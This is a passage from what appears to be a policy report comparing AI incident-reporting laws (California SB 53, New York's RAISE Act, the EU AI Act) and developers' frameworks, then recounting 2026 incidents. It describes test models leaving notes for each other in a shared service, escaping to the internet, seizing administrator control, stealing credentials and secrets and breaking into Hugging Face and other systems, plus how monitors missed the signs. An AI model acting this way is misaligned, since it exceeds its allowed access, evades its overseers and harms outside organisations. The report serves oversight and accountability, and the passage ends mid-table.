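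A harder problem is that the government itself may be a risk. Officials might want a model's hacking ability for their own operations, and could press the company to share it instead of limiting it. Sending the notice to a civilian testing body would reduce this danger but not remove it, because that body belongs to the same government. Google DeepMind's condition that sharing must help safety would have let the company withhold notice in such a case, but also if it expected officials to ask for an inconvenient delay.

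#### Missing capacity

Notifying a government achieves little if nobody who receives the notice can assess it. Anthropic's clause would have allowed the company to notify an agency with no AI specialists. The British and American testing bodies are much better recipients because they already know how to examine models, but their technical staff may still have to persuade other departments to act.

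Voluntary notices also give officials incomplete information. If Anthropic had reported a dangerous model and a competitor had reported nothing, officials could not have told whether the competitor's models were safer or whether it had never promised to report. A reporting rule for all leading developers would solve this problem. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that binding law cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. If every such developer had to report dangerous models, officials could infer something about a company's models when it reported nothing.

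A company might also treat the government's silence as approval. After the review of Astra, OpenAI's president said that the government had requested no changes. A developer that had sent only a brief notice could say the same, and the public might believe that officials had examined its model. To prevent this, a notice could state that a lack of objection does not mean consent.

#### A firmer promise

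These problems are better reasons to make the clause more precise than to omit it. A developer could promise to tell a named civilian agency within a few days of concluding that it cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold, and always before a release or large-scale internal use. A one-page notice could state the threshold, the main evidence, the safeguards in place and the planned release date.

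A precautionary default is easier to defend for a notice to a government than for a pause, because it would create much less of the pressure that Karnofsky described. If a company gave notice about a model that later proved harmless, it would lose only some staff time and perhaps have an awkward meeting with officials.

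## Legal reporting duties and their deadlines

California's frontier AI law (SB 53) and the European Union's AI Act require developers to report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from January 2027. These laws set their shortest deadlines for harm that has happened or is about to happen. None sets a similar deadline for telling officials about a dangerous ability that a developer finds in a test.

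### California's SB 53

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. Some of its duties apply to every developer of such a model, and others apply only to large developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million.

Developers must report what the law calls critical safety incidents. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute, lists four kinds:

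- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

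A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm. If a foreign spy service copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft under this law. Only the fourth requires developers to tell the state about a danger before it injures anyone, and it applies only if the model used deception.

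| Duty | Who has it | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report a critical safety incident | Every frontier developer | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| Disclose an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Every frontier developer | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours after discovering the risk |
| Send summaries of risk assessments for internal use | Large developers | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
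| Publish a material change to the framework, with a justification | Large developers | The public | 30 days |
| Publish a report on a new or substantially changed model | Every frontier developer; large ones must summarise their risk assessments | The public | By the time of release |
| Share employees' safety disclosures and the company's responses | Large developers | Officers and directors | At least once a quarter |

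An incident report can be short, but it must give the date, explain why the event qualifies, describe it in plain words and state whether it involved internal use. Developers submit these reports and their summaries on internal use through a confidential portal, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Members of the public can also report incidents there.

The last duty in the table is a legally binding escalation rule. Large developers must give staff who work on catastrophic risks an anonymous way to report a serious danger or a breach of the law. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates, and its directors must see the report and the response within the quarter, unless the report accuses them. OpenAI's own framework does not require the company to tell the board about suspected breaches, and the law partly covers this omission.

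Only California's attorney general can enforce the penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. They apply only to large developers, so a smaller company would not face this fine for failing to report an incident, even though it is required to report.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendments brought an earlier version closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York will ask for the same four items in an incident report as California does, but it kept a shorter deadline. Developers have 72 hours to report in New York and 15 days in California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an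 alert from the law firm Wiley.

The two reporting periods also start at different points. California's starts when the developer discovers a critical safety incident. New York's starts when the developer determines, or reasonably believes, that an incident has occurred, according to the legislative tracker PolicyRisk. If staff reasonably believe on 1 March that an incident has occurred and confirm it on 20 March, the New York report would be due on 4 March. In California, the developer could argue that it discovered the incident only on 20 March and had until 4 April to report it.

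New York also has a 24-hour deadline when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can make rules that add duties, such as follow-up reports after an incident. BillTrack50's January 2026 summary of the amending bill lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

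Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law with incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In early December 2026, the newsletter Transformer described three major proposals in the US Congress, none of which had become law.

California's Office of Emergency Services may let developers comply with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule instead of the state's own, which could simplify reporting.

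### The European Union's timetable

The AI Act's first notice depends on a model's training compute rather than on an incident. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Under Article 52, the provider must then notify the European Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after the model meets the criterion or the provider learns that it will. Companies plan their computing power in advance, so this notice can fall due before training has finished.

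The Act also requires providers of these models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but doesn't specify a number of days. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) does. Signing the code is voluntary. A company that does not sign must still report incidents, but has to find another way to show that it complies with the Act.

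| Event | What the provider must send | Deadline under the Act or the code |
|---|---|---|
| A model meets the systemic-risk criterion, or the provider learns that it will | Notice to the Commission | 2 weeks |
| The provider confirms its safety framework or an update | The framework, without redactions | 5 business days |
| The provider puts a model on the EU market | A Model Report on its risks and safeguards | By the time of the launch |
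| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Initial incident report | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | Initial incident report | 5 days |
| A person's death | Initial incident report | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | Initial incident report | 15 days |

Apart from the first notice, these documents go to the Commission's AI Office. As ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains, a company must report a disruption of infrastructure even if it only reasonably suspects that its model caused it. The company can start with a short report and complete it later. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company must send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

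The graded deadlines make sense because officials can do more about some harms than others in the first days. A power company may need help at once, while an investigation into discrimination loses little by starting two weeks later. Developers get more time to report a death than the theft of a model's weights, which is odd, but one explanation is that a thief can use stolen weights to cause further harm.

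The Commission has published a form for these reports, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked* notes that the Commission's more detailed draft guidance on serious incidents covers only the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, and not the duty on providers of general-purpose models.

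#### What changed in August 2026

The duties on providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

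In the EU, a fine can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million there, but at most $1 million in California for failing to report one incident. Large developers have a much stronger financial reason to meet the European deadlines, although the damage to their reputation from a public lawsuit by California's attorney general could far outweigh the fine.

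### One incident under three laws

Suppose a developer in San Francisco has a model large enough for all three laws to apply and sells it in the United States and Europe. On Monday 1 March 2027, the model gets out of its restricted environment and attacks a hospital in Rotterdam. The attack permanently destroys part of the hospital's records system, and three patients suffer serious injuries as a result. The developer learns all this at 9:00 that morning, while other patients are still in danger.

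| Due | Law | Recipient | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 2 March, 9:00 | California and New York | An authority that can respond, such as the police | Imminent risk of death or serious injury: 24 hours |
| Wednesday 3 March | EU | AI Office | Irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure: 2 days |
| Thursday 4 March, 9:00 | New York | The new office in the Department of Financial Services | Critical safety incident: 72 hours |
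| Tuesday 16 March | California | Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident: 15 days |
| Wednesday 31 March | EU | AI Office | First update, four weeks after the initial report |
| Monday 14 June, if the developer resolves the incident on 15 April | EU | AI Office | Final report: 60 days after resolution |

The AI Office would receive its report 13 days before California's Office of Emergency Services. The developer might notify the Californian office earlier under the 24-hour rule, but that rule lets it choose another suitable authority, which for a hospital in Rotterdam would probably be a Dutch one.

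Small changes to the facts would make a large difference.

| Change to the facts | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital recovers all its records | Still due on 16 March | Due on 16 March, because the disruption is reversible but the injuries are serious |
| A criminal orders the attack and the model obeys | Probably no report, because nobody lost control of the model and the harm is far below the catastrophic level | Still due on 3 March |
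| The model enters the hospital's network but causes no harm | No report, unless the model deceived its developer in a way that shows greater catastrophic risk | Possibly due on 6 March, as a serious cybersecurity breach |
| A thief copies the weights and nobody is hurt | No report | Due on 6 March |

New York's law probably counts the same events as California's, since the two are now closely aligned. A faster deadline doesn't help if an event falls outside the definition. The third change is the most realistic, since The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that none of the break-ins that AI companies disclosed in the summer of 2026 triggered California's SB 53.

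To save effort, a developer could prepare one report for everyone. In the original example, it could send the European report to all three recipients on 3 March and meet every deadline except the 24-hour ones. This would probably be sensible, because the European report requires more detail than the American ones. But the lawyers would still have to check each definition. Some companies may hesitate to send California a report that its law does not require, although the law expressly encourages voluntary reports about models below its size threshold.

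### Why developers keep two documents

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and makes the commitments in it legally binding, even those that no other law requires. A cautious lawyer will therefore want the framework to contain little beyond what the law requires. OpenAI and Anthropic both put their more ambitious plans in separate voluntary policies.

The Frontier Governance Framework also covers a broader range of harms than the Preparedness Framework. It uses the legal definitions, which set a much lower threshold for severe harm, and it includes harmful manipulation, such as election interference, though OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory. OpenAI explains that the Preparedness Framework can use its own definition of catastrophe and does not depend on how much computing power went into a model. The Frontier Governance Framework, however, omits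 the halt at the Critical level.

Under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, staff who respond to an incident check whether any law requires a report, and consider whether "any other type of external outreach is advisable", including under voluntary commitments. If they must report, they send the information to the appropriate authorities "within the required deadlines". The framework does not list those deadlines or name the authorities. OpenAI's internal plan defines incidents more broadly than the laws do, which should help staff notice events before anyone has decided whether they are reportable.

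Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework also covers how the company responds to safety incidents. Neither framework can change the legal deadlines, so both matter more for what happens before a report, such as who investigates and who decides whether an event meets the definition.

Keeping a voluntary policy separate from the compliance framework lets a company try a new test or an ambitious security goal without risking a fine each time it falls short. If every promise were enforceable, companies would probably make fewer. However, readers may mistake a strong voluntary promise for a legal one. The company can also remove such a promise without publishing a justification, which the law requires within 30 days for material changes to the compliance framework.

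SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk anywhere, including in their voluntary policies. A company could therefore face a penalty if its voluntary policy described a safeguard that the company knew did not exist. It would not face one for openly changing the policy or for making an honest and reasonable mistake.

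### The missing notice of dangerous abilities

The California Legislature wrote in its findings that incident reporting lets the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge in frontier artificial intelligence models". But the reporting duty it created covers only incidents, which do not include test results.

Suppose that on 5 January 2027 a developer's tests show that an unreleased model could help novices make a biological weapon. Nobody has misused the model. Employees continue to use it internally, and the company plans to release it on 1 June.

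| Document | When officials receive it | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| EU systemic-risk notice | Possibly before the tests | That the model is very large |
| California's internal-use summary | 1 April, if the last one was sent on 1 January | The risks from internal use that the company has assessed |
| California's public report | By 1 June | A summary of the risk assessments and their results |
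| EU Model Report | By 1 June | The risks and safeguards in more detail |
| Incident reports under all three laws | Never, unless an incident occurs | Nothing about the test |

The first document that could mention the finding is the summary of catastrophic risk from internal use, which arrives 86 days after the tests. The summary might omit the finding, because a company could reasonably judge that a model poses little biological risk while only its own vetted staff can use it. Officials would then learn of the danger from the reports due at launch, 147 days after the tests, and might have no time to prepare. If the company never released the model, those reports would never be due.

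The internal-use summaries are still the closest thing to a capability notice in American law. They suit risks such as sabotage by a misaligned model or a model escaping its developer's control, because internal use alone can cause them. The summaries are due every three months, but a company can propose a slower schedule if it is reasonable. The state must keep them confidential and limit access to officials who need them. The clause that lets California pass incident reports and employees' disclosures to the federal government does not mention the summaries, so it is unclear how easily a warning could reach federal experts on biological weapons.

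Employees can also alert the authorities. SB 53 protects staff responsible for addressing catastrophic risks if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety. Such a report could reveal a hidden test result within days, but it depends on one person being sure enough, and brave enough, to go outside the company.

#### Whether the law should require it

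There are good reasons for reporting duties to begin with incidents. An injured patient or a stolen file is usually easier to identify than a dangerous ability, which may take uncertain tests and expert judgement to detect. Reporting an incident also reveals less about a company's unreleased products than reporting test results would. And a duty to report test results could lead a company to test less or write down fewer conclusions, for fear that a regulator would later ask why it hadn't reported sooner.

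SB 53 already requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risk. A legislature could also require them to notify the state within a few days of finding that a model has reached one, or that they cannot rule it out. Officials would then not need to define every dangerous ability themselves, which weakens the objection that such abilities are hard to define. However, companies could respond by setting their thresholds higher or describing them more vaguely, so the state would need some power to reject inadequate thresholds, or a minimum list of its own.

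The concern that reporting duties discourage testing is more serious. A legal duty to test would reduce it, because a company could not avoid a report by choosing not to test. The EU comes closer to this than California, because its AI Act requires providers to evaluate models with systemic risk, and the Model Report must include the results. But the EU sets no early deadline for reporting a worrying result before launch.

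California may soon go further. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that the state will need to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations in November for expanded incident reporting, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and a state power to order an emergency shutdown. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom said on 1 December that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on these recommendations, and that he planned an executive order to help agencies prepare. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work for "full incident reporting".

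None of this is law yet. Broader incident reporting alone would not change the outcome in the biological example, because no incident occurs in it. The proposal for independent testing could help more if testers had to report dangerous findings to the state immediately.

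## How the incidents of 2026 were reported

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI models had reached the internet during tests of their hacking ability and broken into other organisations' systems. Hugging Face had itself detected the intrusion by OpenAI's models, several days before it learned whose models they were. The organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed the intrusions.

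### Who was told, and when

The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August and from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

| Step | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's three incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Internet access from 8 July; break-in from 11 to 13 July | The earliest in April; no exact dates |
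| Detection | 19 July; OpenAI linked it to Hugging Face on 20 July | 23 July; Anthropic had identified all three by 24 July |
| Notice to the affected party | 20 July | 27 July; Anthropic was still trying to reach one of the three on 30 July |
| Notice to executives | No date | No date |
| Notice to the board | Briefings to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), with no date for the first | No date for the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
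| Notice to authorities | No date | No date |
| Public disclosure | 21 July | 30 July |

OpenAI notified Hugging Face the day after its own alert, but nine days after the break-in began. The notice identified OpenAI's models as the attacker but came too late to serve as a warning. Hugging Face had already announced the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that the models had stored on another service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

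In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, it published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. Anthropic contacted the affected organisations three days after identifying the incidents, a period that included a weekend. Before that, nobody had noticed the earliest incidents for about three months.

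Both companies gave far less detail about their own leaders. OpenAI wrote that its teams reported regularly to executives during the response. In its first public announcement, OpenAI (2026) said it was regularly briefing the SSC on its new security controls and their impact. It did not say when the briefings began, or whether the committee had heard about any of the warning signs before the break-in. A letter on the website of US Rep. Casar's office asks Anthropic for a report as thorough as OpenAI's, with a complete timeline. It calls Anthropic's unwillingness to provide information requested by members of Congress "deeply concerning".

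### Whether either company filed a legal report

OpenAI's account of its initial response mentions outside lawyers, the security firm CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, two research organisations, and JFrog, which makes the software that OpenAI's models had exploited. Anthropic's announcement mentions the affected organisations, its testing partner Irregular, the public software registry PyPI, and METR. Neither mentions a report to California's Office of Emergency Services or the European Commission's AI Office, or explains why none was due.

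The companies may still have filed reports. They submit reports to California through a confidential portal and may have no reason to announce a filing. The Next Web found that none of the summer's break-ins triggered California's law, which would explain the absence of a compulsory report there, but a company could still have filed voluntarily.

It is harder to determine whether EU rules required a report. If the five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches applied from 20 July, when OpenAI made the connection, its first report was due on 25 July. But the AI Act's duties fall on companies that put models on the EU market, and OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did sell, played a smaller part by repeating one of the attacks and copying private data into a public dataset. A regulator could argue that this was enough to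 require a report, and OpenAI could reply that the version tested lacked the safeguards of the one it sold. In either case, the Commission could not yet impose fines in July.

Some authorities learned of incidents in other ways. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in a test, and the model took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute reported this itself on 4 August, as Anthropic later acknowledged.

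### The warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble more than six weeks before the break-in. The models, working as agents, had found that they could leave notes for one another in Artifactory, a service OpenAI ran to let them install software. They had also found ways to reach the internet through it.

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the improvised message board, and forbidden internet access | The significance did not reach the leaders who later handled the July outage |
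| 27 June | An alert about agents scanning the internal network, which responders traced to a hacking test called ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | Evidence that agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory | Took the service offline, fixed known weaknesses and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |

Agents were back on the internet the day after the tests resumed. OpenAI conceded in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals should have led to an earlier response.

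Different people held different parts of the evidence. The team that saw the message board in May was not in charge of security incidents, and the leaders in charge of the July response did not know how much the agents were communicating. The June responders knew about the message board but did not think it was a reason to stop the test.

OpenAI was much quicker to report the software flaw. It told JFrog about the weakness in Artifactory on 6 July, one day after opening a security incident. Security teams have long reported flaws to the software's maker, so staff knew whom to contact. They had no similar custom for reporting a group of agents that had started passing notes and evading restrictions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that even after the break-in, the company at first understood the incident mainly as a security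 issue. That classification affects who hears about a problem, because a security team will look for the vulnerability in the network and may not ask why the model exploited it.

### How one disclosure led to others

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to begin its review two days later. Anthropic examined 141,006 test runs and stopped all its hacking tests on the first day. By the second day it had found incidents that had gone unnoticed since the spring. In a later assessment, Anthropic counted four incidents instead of three. By then it had signed an agreement for METR to investigate them independently.

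Meta then disclosed that one of its models had hacked a company during a test conducted by Irregular. According to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026), Irregular said the incident involved a test-environment problem that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Google's Gemini had hacked three companies in May, also in tests by Irregular, but Google confirmed this only after The Wall Street Journal inquired.

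These cases are good evidence for disclosing incidents publicly as well as to a regulator. A confidential report from OpenAI to California would not have prompted Anthropic to search its records unless officials had passed on a warning. Anthropic's search was quick, which suggests that the evidence was easy to find.

OpenAI's account of the incidents expanded between July and September. On 28 July, it described a "small number of cases" in which its models had used exposed credentials on other services. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that the company had notified dozens of third parties by late September. OpenAI contacted them on a rolling basis, starting with cases in which its models might have bypassed security controls, disrupted a service or otherwise harmed a website. Some agents had only posted unwanted material on other people's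 sites, which OpenAI calls "agent spam".

Some critics said OpenAI was too slow to disclose incidents. On 18 June, one of its agents got into an Australian government portal for health statistics. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made this public after a phone call with Sam Altman, and complained that the company had taken too long to reveal it. The portal held only aggregate data, and the government said the agent had not accessed personal information. Collins (2026), in *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*, made a similar complaint about another case.

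OpenAI can fairly say that its review was enormous and that it had to establish the facts before contacting people. This justifies delaying a full public account, but it is a weaker reason for delaying a short private notice, because a website's owner can check their own records while the investigation continues.

### The procedures the companies have described

OpenAI announced changes to its incident procedures in August and added a voluntary framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour on 16 September. Anthropic's July announcement focused on preventing and detecting incidents and did not set out a comparable procedure for handling them.

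| Stage | OpenAI, August and September | Anthropic, 30 July |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Automated monitors examine models' reasoning and actions during training and tests; any employee can flag a case | More continuous monitoring of test transcripts and better tools for investigating them |
| Severity | Levels that determine the response, still in development in August | No scale |
| Internal notice | Alerts to security and research staff, at any hour for the most severe | No general rule |
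| Authority to act | Clearer rules on who can stop a run, isolate a system or approve a restart | No general rule |
| Notice to affected parties | "Where appropriate", with someone responsible for coordinating it | Direct contact in these cases, but no general rule |
| Public disclosure | 6 or 12 business days for simpler cases | No general deadline |

The severity levels are meant to address the kind of warning sign that staff missed in May and June. OpenAI's examples of behaviour that may require escalation include attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents and bypassing another company's security. A responder would not have to decide first whether the problem was a security issue or an alignment issue.

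OpenAI's 30-minute pause rule for severe alarms could also have stopped the tests on 19 July before agents stole the company's secrets. The first alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents stole access tokens and used cloud credentials to read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets. OpenAI dates this theft to 14:43. If the alert had paged responders at once and they had followed the new rule, the tests would have stopped by about 12:33.

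OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. But for its investigation, the company had used hindsight to improve its monitors' ability to spot the kinds of behaviour involved, and a future incident may look different. An alert also helps only if people act on it, and on 27 June they let the test continue.

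#### The deadlines for public disclosure

Under the September framework, OpenAI sorts cases into three groups. Fried and Sabin report that the company will disclose a case within six business days if it is ready to disclose, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Cases that need a larger investigation take longer, and are generally complex and involve third parties. Employees who want to disclose an incident but are overruled can appeal to senior leadership.

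These are the most precise disclosure deadlines in either company's procedures, but they are tightest when outsiders are least likely to need the information. The public should hear within weeks if a model hides a mistake during training, but the investigation may have no fixed end if a model breaks into a hospital's network. Some delay is justified, because publishing details before the hospital has fixed its network could help other attackers. OpenAI says it may issue an initial notice before an investigation is complete. Requiring this would solve much of the problem.

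The framework also cannot shorten the time before anyone notices an incident. The oldest of the six cases that OpenAI disclosed with it took place in October 2025, but *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes all six as behaviour observed in the previous six months. This suggests that the oldest case went unnoticed for more than four months.

### Harm before any threshold decision

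Rules built around capability thresholds assume that a developer can finish testing a model before the model does any harm. In these incidents the harm occurred during the tests. OpenAI was still running tests to gather evidence for a decision about the models' hacking ability, so it did not yet have a finding to send to the Safety Advisory Group or the board.

The way developers run such tests adds to the danger. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure its models' full capabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol already had protections for customer use, but they did not apply in the test. A requirement to have safeguards ready before release also did not protect against a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

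Anthropic's incidents show a different weakness, one that a lower threshold for dangerous hacking would not have fixed. The models got online because someone had left a connection open, and they used basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords. A model well below any such threshold could have done much of the same harm. Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

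Thresholds could still help if developers applied the precautionary default to the test itself, containing each model as if it already had the ability they were testing for. Anthropic has similarly written that test environments increasingly need the same security as its other systems. However, strict isolation can make a test less realistic, and a developer may then underestimate what the model could do on the open internet. Stopping all tests for a long time would be worse, because the company would no longer know what its models could do.

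Better containment would not settle who must be told when it fails. OpenAI's incident clause can apply without a finding that a threshold has been met, but only after staff recognise an event as a potential safety incident. On 28 July, OpenAI said it would review the matter with the SSC and the Safety Advisory Group under the Preparedness Framework once its investigation was complete, so the framework's formal process came near the end of the response. Anthropic must tell its board about serious breaches of its policy, but that duty might not apply to a badly configured test, which may not be a breach.

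A more useful trigger would be a model under test reaching a system it was not supposed to reach. Staff or software could recognise this without judging how capable the model was, and a short notice could go to the board committee within a day. OpenAI's agents first used Artifactory to reach the internet on 26 May, and staff noticed forbidden access around that time. This trigger could have alerted the SSC about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

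The rule would also produce many trivial notices, since agents often only read a public web page. A company could limit the rule to cases where a model bypasses a security control or uses someone else's credentials. If someone had noticed the events on 26 May, when agents used exposed Hugging Face credentials to create a repository there, even that narrower rule would have covered them.

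## How the duties changed from one version to the next

In December 2023, OpenAI promised to give its board a monthly report on dangerous abilities and to send directors other documents without being asked. The framework in force when its models broke into Hugging Face contained neither promise. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also rewritten their rules since first publishing them. A revision can add, strengthen, weaken or remove a duty, or move it to another document. The developers' change logs explain many of these revisions but omit some important ones.

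### Anthropic's notice to its board and trust

Under version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust about a decision to release a fully assessed model "before moving forward". Under version 3.4, Anthropic tells the board and the trust "promptly" after the two executives approve a Risk Report. Both versions require notice only after the executives have decided, but version 2.2 guaranteed some time, however short, between the notice and the release.

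| Step | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Staff feedback | Generally used to improve later assessments; "likely" sought before high-stakes decisions | Sought before every approval |
| What the executives decide on | Reports on a particular model's abilities or safeguards | A Risk Report covering several models, every three to six months |
| Notice to the board and LTBT | After the decision, before acting on it | After approval, with no link to a release date |
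| Papers they receive | The report, staff feedback and any outside feedback | The report and staff feedback |

Suppose the executives decided on 1 March to release a model on 15 March. Version 2.2 required them to send the papers before the release, but they could wait until the evening of the 14th. Under version 3.4, the board and the LTBT may receive no notice of the decision if the release falls between two Risk Reports. This clearly weakens the duty, and the loss of a notice for each fully assessed model matters more than the change from "before" to "promptly".

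Anthropic's change log gives no reason for the later notice and refers readers to a separate summary of version 3.0. One likely reason is that a Risk Report covers many models, so it is not tied to any one release. That would explain why the notice no longer mentions a release, but Anthropic could still have kept a short notice for each major launch.

The executives must now receive staff feedback before they approve a report. Under the old rule, they could make an ordinary decision first and use the feedback to improve the next assessment. The change gives employees a chance to influence the decision, which the directors and trustees are no longer guaranteed.

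The LTBT has gained power over arguments from marginal risk. In version 2.2, the exception for careless competitors was a footnote to the clause on policy changes, which suggests that using it would have required the board's approval but only consultation with the LTBT. Version 3.4 requires explicit approval from both if marginal risk plays a major role.

### Anthropic's tests, reviews and readers

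In October 2024, Anthropic dropped the idea of having its board approve tests in advance, explaining that its most accurate tests changed too often for this to be practical. Directors are also poorly placed to judge the details of a biology test. But a board that approves tests in advance knows which results should worry it, and executives cannot then choose an easier test after seeing a bad score.

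The same revision required a full round of tests after six months of accumulated improvements, up from three. A full round was also due after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as extra computing power. Version 3.4 sets no fixed interval for testing. Instead, Anthropic must publish Risk Reports on a schedule and include test results for each model they cover.

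The newer rule is weaker at finding a danger early but stronger at informing the public about it. Previously, a company could test on time and publish only a summary when it released the model. Now it must publish a full assessment at least every six months, but the schedule doesn't require it to test a model halfway through training.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave the LTBT the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. It also made regular briefings a requirement. Under version 2.2, the LTBT received reports and gave its views on policy changes, but it could not order an independent check of what executives told it. The new powers partly make up for the later notice, although the trustees have to decide to use them.

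Anthropic narrowed the circulation of unredacted Risk Reports in July 2026. Until then, all staff with the company's regular level of clearance were supposed to receive them. At least 200 employees must now receive them, and the rest of the regular-clearance staff receive a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained that some important information is too sensitive to share so widely and that the company keeps growing.

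The change weakened a rule that was only months old. Employees still see more than they did under version 2.2, which entitled most regular-clearance staff only to summaries. But a fixed minimum of 200 people covers a smaller share of the company as it grows, from 5% of a staff of 4,000, for example, to 2% of a staff of 10,000. The same revision required Anthropic to disclose each redaction in the public version, which Anthropic said it was already doing.

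Breach reports have changed in several ways.

| Part of the duty | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can receive a staff report | The RSO, with a route to the board for complaints about the RSO | The RSO and at least one executive outside the RSO's control, with a board member for complaints about the RSO |
| Regular updates to the board | Substantial cases and overall trends | All reports, every quarter, including unsubstantiated ones |
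| Prompt notice to the board | Any breach that poses a material risk | A staff report that Anthropic substantiates and that involves a material safety risk |
| Public information | Periodic releases about reports of possible breaches | Optional notice of serious breaches |

The duty to inform the board is stronger overall, because it is now harder to keep the board uninformed. But the rule on prompt notice has a small new gap. If an internal review finds a serious breach that no employee has reported, the current wording does not clearly require Anthropic to tell the board. Anthropic also no longer firmly promises to give the public periodic information.

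Version 2.2 required Anthropic to prepare for emergencies, such as the theft of a model's weights, and to run exercises. Version 3.4 omits this duty, but Anthropic's separate compliance framework covers its response to safety incidents, so at least part of the duty has moved there. When Anthropic dropped the requirement to notify the US government from the policy, no other document covered it.

### OpenAI's reports to its board

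Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, information went to the board automatically. The preparedness team sent a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), the company's leadership and the board. The report covered test results, signs of misuse, forecasts and possible protective measures. When the SAG's chair forwarded a case to leadership, the board received it too.

In the April 2025 version, OpenAI promises the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) "visibility into processes" and lets it demand reports. This version no longer includes the monthly report, the automatic copies or the promise that directors would not need to ask. OpenAI's change log lists twelve key changes, including a clearer account of governance, but not these removals.

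| Duty or power | December 2023 | April 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
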